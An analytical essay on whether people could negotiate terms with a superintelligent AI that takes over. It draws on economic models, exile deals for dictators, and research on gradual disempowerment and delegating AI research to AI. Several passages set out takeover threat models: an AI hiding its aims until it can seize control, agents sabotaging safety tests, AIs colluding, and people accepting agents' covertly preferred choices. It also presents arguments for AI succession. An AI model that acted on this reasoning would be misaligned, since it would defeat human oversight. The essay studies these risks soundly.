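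A colony on Mars would be between 3 and 22 light-minutes from Earth. If its computers accepted messages from Earth, an AI might be able to break into them by radio. If it sent a ship instead, the journey would take well under a year with present-day rockets, and the machines on board would need no air or food.

A head start would not help the colonists much either. Suppose they have a city of a million people when the AI lands 100 tonnes of machinery that can copy itself and doubles in mass every year. Twenty years later, the machinery would weigh about 100 million tonnes. The city would have about 1.5 million people if its population grew at 2% a year, which is fast by present standards.

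People could try to go much further. If a ship leaves for another star and a faster one follows later, then, counting from the first ship's departure:

time until capture = head start × pursuer's speed / (pursuer's speed − ship's speed)

Suppose people flee at 1% of the speed of light, far faster than any spacecraft yet built, and the AI's ship follows 100 years later at 10%. The ship catches them 100 × 10 / (10 − 1) ≈ 111 years after they left, or 11 years after it set out. By then they have covered about a quarter of the distance to the nearest star.

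If the AI's ship were no faster than the refugees' ship, it would reach their new home 100 years after they did. They could put off being caught by never stopping, but then they would have to live on whatever they had brought with them. They could also scatter in a thousand ships, but a pursuer that copied itself would need only ten doublings to send a ship after each one.

The expansion of the universe offers one way out. Some galaxies are so far away that a ship leaving today at nearly the speed of light could just reach them, while one leaving a century later never could. But to escape with a century's head start, people would have to travel almost exactly as fast as the AI for billions of years.

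Hardly anyone could leave Earth in any case. The world's population grows by about 70 million a year, or roughly 190,000 a day. At 100 passengers per rocket, just keeping the number of people on Earth from rising would take about 1,900 launches a day.

An AI might not bother to chase a few thousand people who were already light-years away, but it would have a good reason to stop them from leaving if it feared rivals, as Nate Soares expects it would. At that distance they would be hard to reach or monitor, and they would have centuries to build a rival AI.

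A victorious AI might also reach Mars before people do, in which case Mars would be no refuge from it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that Musk now suggests humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

### Rival AIs as hosts

A second superintelligence might be strong enough to refuse the first, but no bunker or colony would be. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), presents a model in which such rivals protect people. In it, an AI that cares nothing for human welfare wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and it needs zinc that people own. Thompson works out when the AI would buy the zinc and when it would take it. He starts with fairly strong humans and then worsens their position.

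At the start, people can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or capping its electricity. The AI would gain most from theft if nobody responded, but it gains more from trade than from theft followed by punishment. So it trades if it expects people to punish theft. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it. If they would lose 20 by tolerating the theft of the zinc and 30 by punishing the AI, they will tolerate it, and an AI that knows this will steal.

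Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each controlling its own territory. If the AI takes all the zinc people produce, they can move part of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can avoid this by taking only some of the zinc, which Thompson calls skimming. It can either take a lot now and get little in later years, or take a moderate amount every year.

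Let *S* be what the AI gains by stealing everything, *T* what it gains each year by skimming, and *s* what it can still take each year after people have left. Let *δ* be the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. A very patient AI has a *δ* close to 1. Stealing is worth *S* + *sδ*/(1 − *δ*) in total, and skimming is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore skims if:

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

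Suppose that *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20. The AI then skims if *δ* is at least 40/80, or 0.5.

| Weight on next year's gains (*δ*) | Total value of stealing | Total value of skimming | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 109 | 86 | Steals everything |
| 0.5 | 120 | 120 | Is indifferent |
| 0.9 | 280 | 600 | Skims |

Thompson next removes the rivals, which leaves people with nowhere to go. An AI that takes everything still loses by it, because people who expect to lose all their zinc produce little. The formula is the same as before, with a moderate tax in place of skimming. The idea comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He also warns against a proposal from safety researchers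 to build AIs that care little about the long term, in the hope that they will not seek power, because in his model such an AI takes everything.

Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take zinc and no interest in what people produce later. If people produce a lot, it will steal all of it. But they can decide to produce only enough for themselves and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose buying zinc is worth 50 to the AI and getting what it needs elsewhere is worth 40. It will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 80% as much as zinc delivered now. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level. Thompson adapts this argument from research on how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule.

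Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. This usefully corrects the idea that a strong AI with the wrong goals must destroy whatever it can. But he accepts that an AI with a lasting interest in human output might enslave people, and argues only that it would have no reason to be needlessly cruel to them.

In the argument about payment in advance, Thompson also reverses an assumption he made earlier. Both when there are rivals and when there are none, he assumes that the AI gains more by seizing the little that people produce after a robbery than by buying zinc. If that assumption still held, the AI would take whatever people had and never pay in advance. He could reply that a deliberate strike reduces output more than a robbery does. But then billions of people would have to keep up the strike together,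 and Thompson does not consider an AI that threatens to hurt anyone who refuses to work.

### Would an AI want what people make?

In all four situations, Thompson assumes that people produce something the AI wants. He defends this with the principle of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because each hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. Similarly, a superintelligence might be better than people at producing zinc and still leave the job to them, to free its computing power for something harder.

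A surgeon can gain by hiring a secretary even if she types faster herself, but she cannot make a second surgeon or a machine that types for almost nothing. An AI could probably do both. The secretary also does not live on land that the surgeon needs for her hospital. Comparative advantage explains why two parties who both exist and own things can gain from trade, but it does not show that the stronger party gains by leaving the weaker one its land.

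Solar farms yield roughly 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night. Panels on the 6,300 square metres that now feed each person would therefore supply about 63,000 watts, while a human body uses 100. Even if people could manage on a tenth of the land, each of them would have to be worth more to the AI than machines running on 6,300 watts.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kind of work after the tractor arrived, but their owners had to feed them. The number of horses in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

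Thompson briefly discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But a bribe has to offer something the AI wants, and he has assumed that it has no use for what people own.

His model fits better in the early years, while AIs still depend on people to run mines, power stations and chip factories, which gives people some leverage. It would stop fitting once robots could do those jobs for less than it cost to keep the workers alive. An AI's patience would not help people then, and it might even lead the AI to accept the expense of building the robots sooner, because a patient AI would value all the years in which it no longer needed anyone.

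### Would rivals shelter people or settle with each other?

Even if people had something to sell, they would still need to be able to leave. Thompson's AI can take any amount of zinc but doesn't stop people from moving their production to a rival. Governments far weaker than a superintelligence have stopped people from leaving. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after which the flow almost stopped.

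The refugees would also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less from them than the AI they left, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder. The rivalry itself doesn't guarantee this. A rival in an arms race might need the land as much as the first AI did. It might also be another copy of the same model, with the same goals.

Having more rival AIs doesn't always make people safer, either. People can play AIs off against each other only if each AI securely controls its own territory. Thompson notes that when many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, each may have only one chance to take it. An AI that paid in advance for next month's zinc would then risk another AI stealing it first.

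Thompson mentions collusion between AIs as only one of several ways people could lose their exit, but it is a more serious danger than that suggests. The argument that a victor should prefer a deal to a war applies even more strongly between two superintelligences, because each could do the other far more damage than humanity could. They would have good reason to agree on a border, and the agreement could easily include a promise to return anyone who crossed it. They might even be able to go further than two countries can and replace themselves with a single AI that pursued a mixture of their goals, which would leave people with no rival AI to flee to.

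A settlement between AIs need not be bad for people. Suppose one of the AIs cared about humans and was strong enough to win a tenth of the Earth's land. That would be more than twice the area eight billion people would fill at Bangladesh's density, though much less than they now farm. People could live there under that AI's protection even if every other AI was indifferent to them. But their safety would then depend on that AI's concern for them, and the rivalry between AIs would matter only because it stopped the others from taking the land.

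Without that concern, people would be in much the same position as Assad, who is safe as long as Russia would rather keep him than accept whatever Syria might offer for him. Rival AIs could renegotiate their agreement whenever the balance of power between them changed, and each time the host could decide to trade away the people it was sheltering.

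## Who would agree to the handover, and would there be a moment to agree?

On the day Yahya Jammeh agreed to leave The Gambia, he knew who his opponents were, what they wanted and roughly how long he had. He made the decision himself, while he still had something to trade.

Humanity might never have a moment to agree to a handover. An AI could seize control before people knew there was anything to negotiate. People could also give up control so gradually that no single step seemed to matter, or AI companies could delegate their research to AI systems until no person was directing it. More than one of these could happen at once, but some leave more room for a bargain than others.

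### A takeover that relies on surprise

ECOWAS could threaten Jammeh openly because warning him did not weaken its troops. But if a misaligned AI announced its demands while people could still switch it off, its developers could shut it down, retrain it or cut it off from the outside world. It would do better to hide its aims until it was ready to act.

Suppose such an AI has a 30% chance of taking over by surprise, but only a 5% chance once people know what it wants. Leaving aside losses from fighting, it should accept any deal worth more than 30% of what it would gain by taking over, and people might well give up that much to remove the danger. But asking for the deal reveals what the AI wants. After that, people need to offer it only slightly more than 5%, and an AI that foresees this will keep quiet. People could promise in advance not to take advantage of an AI that came forward, but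 this would work only if the AI believed them.

Any deal would have to be made while the AI was strong enough to be worth bargaining with but still needed secrecy, because after that it would have little reason to bargain. That period might last for years if AI improves slowly, but it might not exist if AI improves in jumps. A company might have no reason to bargain with one model, because it can control that model completely, and then have nothing adequate to offer the next.

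*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests one way the period could be long. The first AIs able to do research without human help might worry, as people do, that a superintelligence would not share their goals. If enough of them had influence, they might stop anyone from building one, perhaps for decades. During that time AIs would have an advantage over humanity, but not an overwhelming one. A reader objected that AIs might feel no loyalty to their present goals and would build one anyway. The AIs would also have to restrain every reckless company, which governments have not managed to do.

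Dawda Jawara, the president Jammeh overthrew in 1994, had no time to negotiate either. He escaped on an American warship that happened to be visiting and found refuge abroad, which humanity could not do.

### A loss of power with no date

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small delegations to AI, with no single seizure of power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) begin *Gradual Disempowerment* by asking why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. They attribute this partly to voting and consumer choice, but more to the fact that economies and governments have never been able to run without people.

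In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their work. People spend that money on things they want, so companies make those things, whether or not they care about their customers. If AI did the work, companies would by default stop paying workers, who would then have less influence over what companies make.

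Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had good reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and they can refuse orders. Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used automated police would depend on its citizens even less.

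Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AIs can outbid them. People could easily mistake relative disempowerment for success, which makes it harder to stop before it becomes absolute.

Competition also makes the handover hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on them may fall behind its rivals. Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

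If workers' share of income started at 60% and shrank by a tenth of its value every year, it would take about 17 years to reach 10%, and it would never fall by more than six percentage points in a year. Wages might even rise for a while. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A general strike would be most powerful while wages were rising, when few people would want one. Those workers would have no warning as clear as the troops that faced Jammeh.

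People would also have nobody to negotiate with among the AIs. Each AI might be doing what its user had asked, and none could make promises on behalf of the whole economy. People could still demand terms from other people, such as a law that gave every citizen a fixed share of AI profits. That might be well worth having, but it would be a bargain with governments and companies, and it would last only as long as they could control the AIs.

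Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts of this kind leave out resistance. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the decline but none that would slow it down, such as political movements and open conflict. People also act on what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and it fails. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause an abrupt break in society before any such AI exists, which he calls a social singularity.

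If Jedlička is right, fear of AI could create a moment for bargaining that the technology would not. His criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to explain why AI-run security forces could make it ineffective, and people might protest long before such forces existed. But Jedlička does not show that resistance would be strong enough to change the outcome. A mass movement would also need leaders who could make an agreement on its behalf.

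### What AI companies have already delegated

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has studied how far AI companies are delegating their own work to AI. Its paper *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses "Handoff" to mean delegating all AI research and development to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Handoff is complete when agents develop their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorises the work.

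After a complete Handoff, people would still run governments, armies and power stations, so the world would not yet have been handed over. But misaligned agents in charge of research could pass on their goals to more capable successors and sabotage the tests that might expose them. By the time anyone thought of negotiating, the agents might already have determined what kind of AI people would be negotiating with.

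Pistillo and colleagues divide Handoff into three parts, which have advanced at different speeds.

| What companies delegate | How far it had gone by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doing the work | AI writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase |
| Reviewing the work | People at Anthropic check about 50 records of agent activity a week, out of roughly 50 to 100 million on its main internal platform |
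| Making decisions | People still set the overall direction and approve major steps, but AI "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1% in February |

OpenAI's figures also show fast growth in agent work. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). By November, Pistillo and colleagues report, the figure was 5.7. These numbers measure how much work agents do, not how useful it is.

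In the 26% figure, AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues treat the figure as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over decisions about safety and release. That goes beyond the definition, and they also report that people still make the most important decisions.

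Based on the companies' own forecasts, they expect Handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Fortune reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, able to set its own research questions, by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but says that a system able to design its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable.

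These are mostly forecasts of what AI will be able to do. A company with an automated researcher could still keep the biggest decisions for people, so there might be an identifiable moment after all, when the company chose whether to let its AI approve the next AI. Of all the possible steps toward a handover, this choice would be the most like Jammeh's decision to leave.

But the pressure to delegate grows as people have less work left to hand over. Suppose a project takes people 100 days. If agents do 90 days' worth of that work in one day, the project takes 11 days, and people's work takes up 10 of them. If people then delegate half of their remaining work, the project takes about six days, almost twice as fast. Delegating the same five days' work at the start would have saved only about 5% of the time. Computer scientists call this principle Amdahl's law. It already matters in practice,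 since Anthropic has found that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

Human approval could also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. How worrying that is depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. But managers who cannot follow the work and know a rival may be moving faster have good reason to accept what the agents recommend.

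Most people would know nothing about the handover. Companies decide for themselves what to disclose about Handoff, and each measures it in its own way. A company could give up the last important human decision at an ordinary internal meeting, and even the people there might not realise it.

### Who could sign for humanity?

An AI company could make small bargains on its own authority. It might offer a model money or computing time for evidence that other copies had sabotaged safety research, and it could check the evidence straight away. But an AI with a real chance of taking over might want a share of the future in return for not trying, and a company has no authority to grant that. It can't give away territory, rewrite the law or bind its own government, which would probably object strongly to private talks with an AI known to be misaligned.

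A government could offer more, but only on behalf of its own country, and its successor might not agree. Even if everyone alive today agreed, they could not guarantee what people would do with distant galaxies centuries from now. The people who would have to honour the agreement have not been born, so an AI could not negotiate with them or judge whether to trust them. Many people alive today would also refuse to give anything up, because they don't believe an AI takeover is likely.

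Developers might also stop anyone else from negotiating with their AI. A company could train its AI to refuse offers from outsiders, or teach it false passwords so that outsiders could not prove who they were. Governments might then have to rely on the company to negotiate for them.

Jammeh needed no authority to act for others, because he was giving up his own hold on power after Gambian voters had voted him out. Anyone who signed on humanity's behalf would be giving up something that belonged to billions of other people, and could be tempted to put their own safety first.

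The people around fallen rulers have faced this problem too. Bashar al-Assad reportedly told almost none of his aides that he was leaving Syria. The declaration on Jammeh's exit mentioned his officials, but it could not protect them everywhere. His former interior minister, Ousman Sonko, had fallen out with him and fled to Switzerland a few months before Jammeh left. In 2024 a Swiss court sentenced Sonko to 20 years in prison for crimes against humanity, while Jammeh remained free in Equatorial Guinea.

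An AI might find it much easier to satisfy the signatories than all of humanity. Keeping a thousand people comfortable would take about one eight-millionth of the resources needed to do the same for eight billion. If the AI needed only a few officials or executives to remove its last restrictions, it could promise safety to them and their families and offer nothing to anyone else.

### Why countries might make separate deals

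Rival countries could be tempted in the same way. Suppose ten states face an AI together. They have a 10% chance of winning a war and would do 5 points of damage to the AI by fighting, so the AI would give up at most 15 points out of 100 to avoid it. One state then leaves the alliance and takes important chip factories with it. The other nine have only a 6% chance of winning and could do only 3 points of damage.

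| | All ten states | The nine that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 10% | 6% |
| The AI's cost of fighting | 5 | 3 |
| The most the AI would give up | 15 | 9 |
| An equal share for each state | 1.5 | 1 |

The AI could therefore gain by giving one state up to 6 to leave, which is four times that state's equal share of the best joint deal. If it gave 3, that state would get twice what it could have had in the alliance, and the AI would give up at most 12 in total instead of 15. The other nine would be worse off, and each would then have a reason to leave before another did.

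This works only if the alliance is stronger than the sum of its members' separate strengths. If each state brought exactly a tenth of the alliance's strength, losing one would lower the ceiling by 1.5, and the AI would have no reason to offer that state more than an equal share. But a few countries have most of the advanced chip factories and data centres, and a plan to shut them all down would be worth much less if one country kept running its own.

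Stronger powers have often looked for the faction most willing to sign. In 1835 about 20 Cherokee men signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land east of the Mississippi. The Cherokee government had not authorised them, and its principal chief sent the United States Senate a petition with more than 15,000 names opposing the treaty. The Senate ratified the treaty anyway, by a single vote. In 1838 the army began forcing the Cherokee west, and thousands died.

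An AI would not need to care whether a signature was legitimate either, as long as the people who signed could deliver what it wanted. It would care about holdouts if they could still hurt it. For example, a promise to build no rival AI would be worth little if one laboratory kept working on one. The signatories would have to stop that laboratory themselves or let the AI do it.

### The case for giving up power peacefully

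Some writers think people need not fear losing power peacefully, and so have less need to set terms for it. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) points out that most people have almost no power now. A typical worker can't influence the economy, a single vote almost never decides an election, and nobody asked most people whether they wanted social media. They are still reasonably happy, because they care more about their families, friends and work than about steering civilisation. It might make little difference to them if the officials and bankers they can't influence were AIs.

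The essay compares humanity to the aristocrats who lost their power after the industrial revolution. Their descendants often still have money and nice houses, and they no longer die of smallpox. The poor are much better off too, thanks largely to the generosity of richer societies rather than their ancestors' investments. But the essay accepts that people could end up with nothing if a single AI that did not care about them took everything, or if AIs competed so fiercely that they had nothing to spare.

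Kulveit and colleagues' argument is a reply to much of this. A worker who can't change the economy still benefits because the economy needs workers. If AI replaced all workers, each would lose little personal influence, but together they would lose the main reason for anyone to look after them. The aristocrats are also a selective example. Many British landowners kept their wealth under laws they still helped to write, while many Russian landowners lost everything after 1917.

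In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. He imagines humans and AIs sharing power to the benefit of both. He would not call the outcome peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth or made the planet too hot for humans. On a broader version of this view, sophisticated AIs could deserve a say in the future for the same reason that human children do, and caring mainly about one's own species is a kind of prejudice.

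People who reject the moral argument could still be content with the future Barnett describes, in which they would keep their property and rights. The disagreement is mainly about whether they could keep them. A law that protects human property is only as strong as the courts and police that enforce it, and in a peaceful handover AIs would eventually run those too.

Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, goes further. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that AIs, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably succeed us:

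1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this. Living things copy themselves without understanding how their own minds work, whereas designers could understand and improve the minds they made. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and the beginning of life. In his February talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) urged people to meet the change with courage and a sense of adventure, and to prefer decentralised cooperation to central control based on fear.

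Sutton has held versions of this view for years. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 discussion in which Sutton suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, though not self-driving cars, for example. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google agreed with much of this and added that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. His historical claim is hard to accept, since humans have hunted several species to extinction, including Steller's sea cow.

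The first of Sutton's four steps is also weaker than it looks, because countries have sometimes restricted a technology without a world government, as they did with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. But superintelligence would be harder to restrict, because whoever broke the agreement might gain far more.

Patel accepted all four steps but did not think they settled how people should feel. He said that future humans will be our descendants too, and we would still worry if we expected them to be Nazis. He added that we try to teach children honesty and integrity without planning their lives, and we could try to do the same with AI. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares. Patel replied that people give their children a good education without settling that question.

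Sutton then added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his first step, because if nobody can speak for humanity to stop the succession, nobody can accept it on humanity's behalf either. Individuals could volunteer to enhance themselves or work for AIs, but they could not volunteer on behalf of their neighbours, who would have to live in the same world.

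Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar objection in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most of the essay explains that the idea of AI successors appeals to people who build AI because it lets them feel like heroes when they might otherwise feel guilty. This could explain why the idea spreads, but it does not show that the idea is wrong. In an appendix, he argues directly against the idea. He says most people want their children to inherit the future, so a succession would probably require force or trickery. He also says people alive now have no right to make a decision that could end humanity for everyone who might come later.

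Defenders of succession can reply that refusing also makes a choice for future people, who might have lived longer and better with powerful AI. But if this generation refuses, a later one can still hand over control, whereas a handover probably could not be undone.

Few people in the AI industry seem to want humanity to disappear. But in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who thinks that those who would put AI before people hold very influential positions. Sutton does not run an AI company, but the head of one who agreed with him might see no need for terms when the last important decision came up.

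### What a negotiated handover would require

People could also try to plan a handover by discussing it publicly, setting a date and agreeing terms with the AIs beforehand. Kulveit allows for this in his essay. He thinks a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over power after careful thought, and that this would be very different from losing it through competition.

Such a plan would give humanity a known moment to agree, as Jammeh had. To be useful, the date would have to fall while people could still refuse, which means while they still controlled the electricity and the chip factories and decided which AIs to build. The AIs would also need a representative who could speak for them, including those not yet built. And people would need advice that did not come from the other side. Jammeh could ask his own lawyers what the declaration meant, but people negotiating with a superintelligence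 might need an AI to explain the treaty.

Consent would be the hardest requirement to meet. Only a few governments and companies could stop AI development, but the decision would affect everyone. Even if 90% of the world's people were in favour of a handover, about 800 million would be against it, and more than two billion people are children, who could not vote on it. When Jammeh left The Gambia, nobody who wanted to stay had to go with him, but people who voted against a handover would still have to live under it.

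A trial period might make it easier to agree, because people could take back control if the arrangement went badly. But as long as they could really do that, they would not have given up decisive control. The trial would be a useful test of the AIs, but it would only postpone the decision about the handover.

People who could meet all these requirements could also decide to wait, since they would be able to agree on a common position and stop every company that wanted to move faster. Jammeh did not have that choice. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that humanity could take a thousand years to decide and still end up with far more than the sliver of the universe that AIs might leave it if companies build them soon. Waiting would mainly hurt people alive today, some of whom would die of diseases that advanced AI might have cured. They have the strongest reason to want a deal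 soon, but they would also be making it for everyone born after them.

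## Would a victorious AI gain anything by keeping the bargain?

Suppose an AI made an agreement with people and then grew strong enough to ignore it. The AI might keep its promise simply because it had made one. But if it wanted only to get more of whatever it valued, it would leave people their share only as long as it would lose more than it gained by taking that share.

New governments face the same choice about the rulers they replace, and they often leave them alone.

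### Why new governments leave old rulers alone

Some fallen rulers keep enough power to protect themselves. Augusto Pinochet gave up the presidency of Chile in 1990 but commanded the army until March 1998. In May 1993, after news that a court was reopening an inquiry into army payments to his son, soldiers in combat dress gathered near the presidential palace. No Chilean government tried to put Pinochet on trial in those years. Police in London arrested him seven months after he gave up his command.

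Other deposed rulers depend on a host country. Mengistu Haile Mariam, the former dictator of Ethiopia, has lived in Zimbabwe since 1991. An Ethiopian court sentenced him to death in 2008, but Zimbabwe refused to extradite him, and Ethiopia had little to gain from a serious dispute over one ageing exile.

Foreign backers and courts matter too. In November 2011 Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen agreed to resign under a deal arranged by neighbouring Gulf states, and parliament passed a law giving him immunity. The new government, which needed those states' money and support, kept its word and left Saleh at liberty in the capital, although he still had friends in the army. He later helped the Houthi rebels drive that government out.

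Breaking the promise may also make the next ruler less willing to leave. Suppose that jailing an exile is worth 2 units to the countries that arranged his exit, but raises the chance of the next ruler fighting on from 10% to 30%. If such a fight would do them 15 units of harm, the broken promise does them an expected 3 units of harm (20% of 15). That is more than they gain, so they should object to it. The new government may care less, because the next ruler to fall will probably be in another country, although its own leaders may need a safe exit one day.

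An AI that controlled the world would have few of these reasons. It would need no loans, and it would control any court that might try it. No host could object, unless a rival AI had chosen to shelter people. Because there is only one humanity, the AI would never need to persuade another to surrender. Any remaining reasons would have to come from people's ability to help or harm it, or from someone else whose opinion mattered to it.

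### Why Barnett expects a settlement

Matthew Barnett thinks the costs of war are reason enough for an AI to settle. In a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), he points out that a large share of social scientists, perhaps most, regard war as usually costlier and riskier than trade for rational parties who are well informed and able to negotiate. This is largely true whether or not the parties share values. In simple economic models, people care only about their own ends, so everyone is misaligned with everyone else, yet they still mostly trade.

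In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues for giving AIs some legal freedoms, so that an AI with unusual goals could pursue them openly and would have less reason to deceive people or escape. Many safety researchers instead want to stop AIs from gaining any independence. Barnett does not think peace is guaranteed, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if AI transforms the world this century.

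The usual reply is that even if the AI would negotiate, people might get very little. Because the AI can always fight instead, people can get no more than the resources it would need to defeat them. Engineering a disease or destroying a few harvests would take far fewer resources than eight billion people need to live. People could threaten to destroy things the AI wanted, perhaps with a device that went off automatically if they died. But if the AI had spread to enough places, even all the world's nuclear weapons might not destroy enough to make up the difference.

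So even if Barnett is right about the settlement, most people could be much worse off than they are now. The terms might provide for only a small part of humanity. The AI could also revise them, since it would have less reason to keep the bargain if people became easier to defeat each year.

### When neither side can rely on the other

Barnett sees no good reason to expect the usual causes of war between rational parties to apply to humans and AIs, but Goldstein argues that two of them are unusually likely to.

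One problem is that the two sides may disagree about who would win. A score on a test of AI ability can't be converted into a chance of military victory. People and AIs have never fought a war, so there is no record to go by, and some weapons that work on people would do nothing to machines. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Many people might assume that an AI could only ever be an obedient tool, and so put humanity's chance of winning at 100%.

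Such a disagreement can rule out a deal, as with the ruler who overrated his chances. If an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning and people think they have a 50% chance, no division can satisfy both unless both sides expect the war to destroy at least about a third of the prize. The AI could try to correct the mistake by showing what it can do, but a convincing demonstration might kill people or teach them how to defend themselves.

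The other cause is a shift in power. Suppose people and an AI divide 100 this year and 100 next year, and a war in either year would destroy a fifth of what is left to divide. People have a 90% chance of winning now but only 10% next year. If they fight now, they can expect 90% of 160, which is 144. If they wait, they can get at most 100 this year. Next year the AI could expect 72 from a war, so it would leave them at most 28. Waiting therefore gets people at most 128, so they do better by attacking now.

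Both sides would prefer a deal that gave people everything this year and half of everything next year to an immediate war. People would get 150 instead of the 144 they could expect from war, and the AI would get 50 instead of 16. But next year the AI could get 72 by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept 50, and people know this in advance. War breaks out, even though nobody has misjudged anything, because the AI cannot credibly promise to keep the deal.

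Goldstein thinks AI makes this problem worse because its abilities can jump. When power shifts slowly, the two sides can adjust their terms gradually. Some concessions would also shift power. Agreeing to keep an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, while agreeing to remove it would weaken people.

A lasting bargain also needs limits that both sides recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often hold back at an obvious line, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to notice a crossing. Goldstein points out that many of these lines depend on the two sides being alike. Each army spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI might have no civilians. He suggests giving AIs their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list that matches each human city with a cluster of computers.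 This would make a breach easier to see, but it would not deter the AI if people could no longer reach its computers.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that they can trade with people repeatedly. Suppose an AI gained 5 a year from this trade and could seize 40 by cheating. Cheating would leave it worse off after eight years. But if robots took over most of the work and the gain from trade fell to 0.1 a year, that would take 400 years. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" (quoted in Mohseni, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, 2026). An AI that had already won would very probably be one of these.

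### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni works out when an AI that cares nothing for people would still leave them as well off as they were before it existed. In his model, people get a share *x* of all resources and the AI gets the rest. Human well-being is:

1 − *e*^(−*sx*)

Here *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held all resources and *s* was 1, so their well-being was 1 − 1/*e*, or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, so people can reach the same level with a share of 1/*s*, which is a tenth of the resources if AI makes them ten times as productive.

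The AI's output is proportional to the resources it keeps, but it needs people for some of its work. Unless they receive enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure, its output falls to a fraction *θ* of what it would otherwise be. Mohseni calls *θ* the AI's independence, which ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where its output doesn't depend on them.

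Suppose that sustaining human labour takes 5% of resources, and that the AI could produce 100 units of output with all the resources and full human help.

| AI's independence | Output with no human help | Output if people help and get 10% | Does the AI gain by paying 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 90 | Yes |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | No |
| 100% | 100 | 90 | No |

At 50% independence, the AI would gain from any payment below half of all resources, and people need only a tenth. At 95%, it would just break even by paying the 5% that keeps people working. In general, both sides can come out ahead only if:

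*θ* < 1 − the larger of the two shares (the one people need to be as well off as before, and the one that sustains their labour)

In the example, the limit is 90%. The formula does not include the AI's capability. Making the AI a thousand times as productive raises its output with and without people in the same proportion, so human help is still worth the same share. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of AI's labour, chips and electricity still depends on people, as well as how capable AI is.

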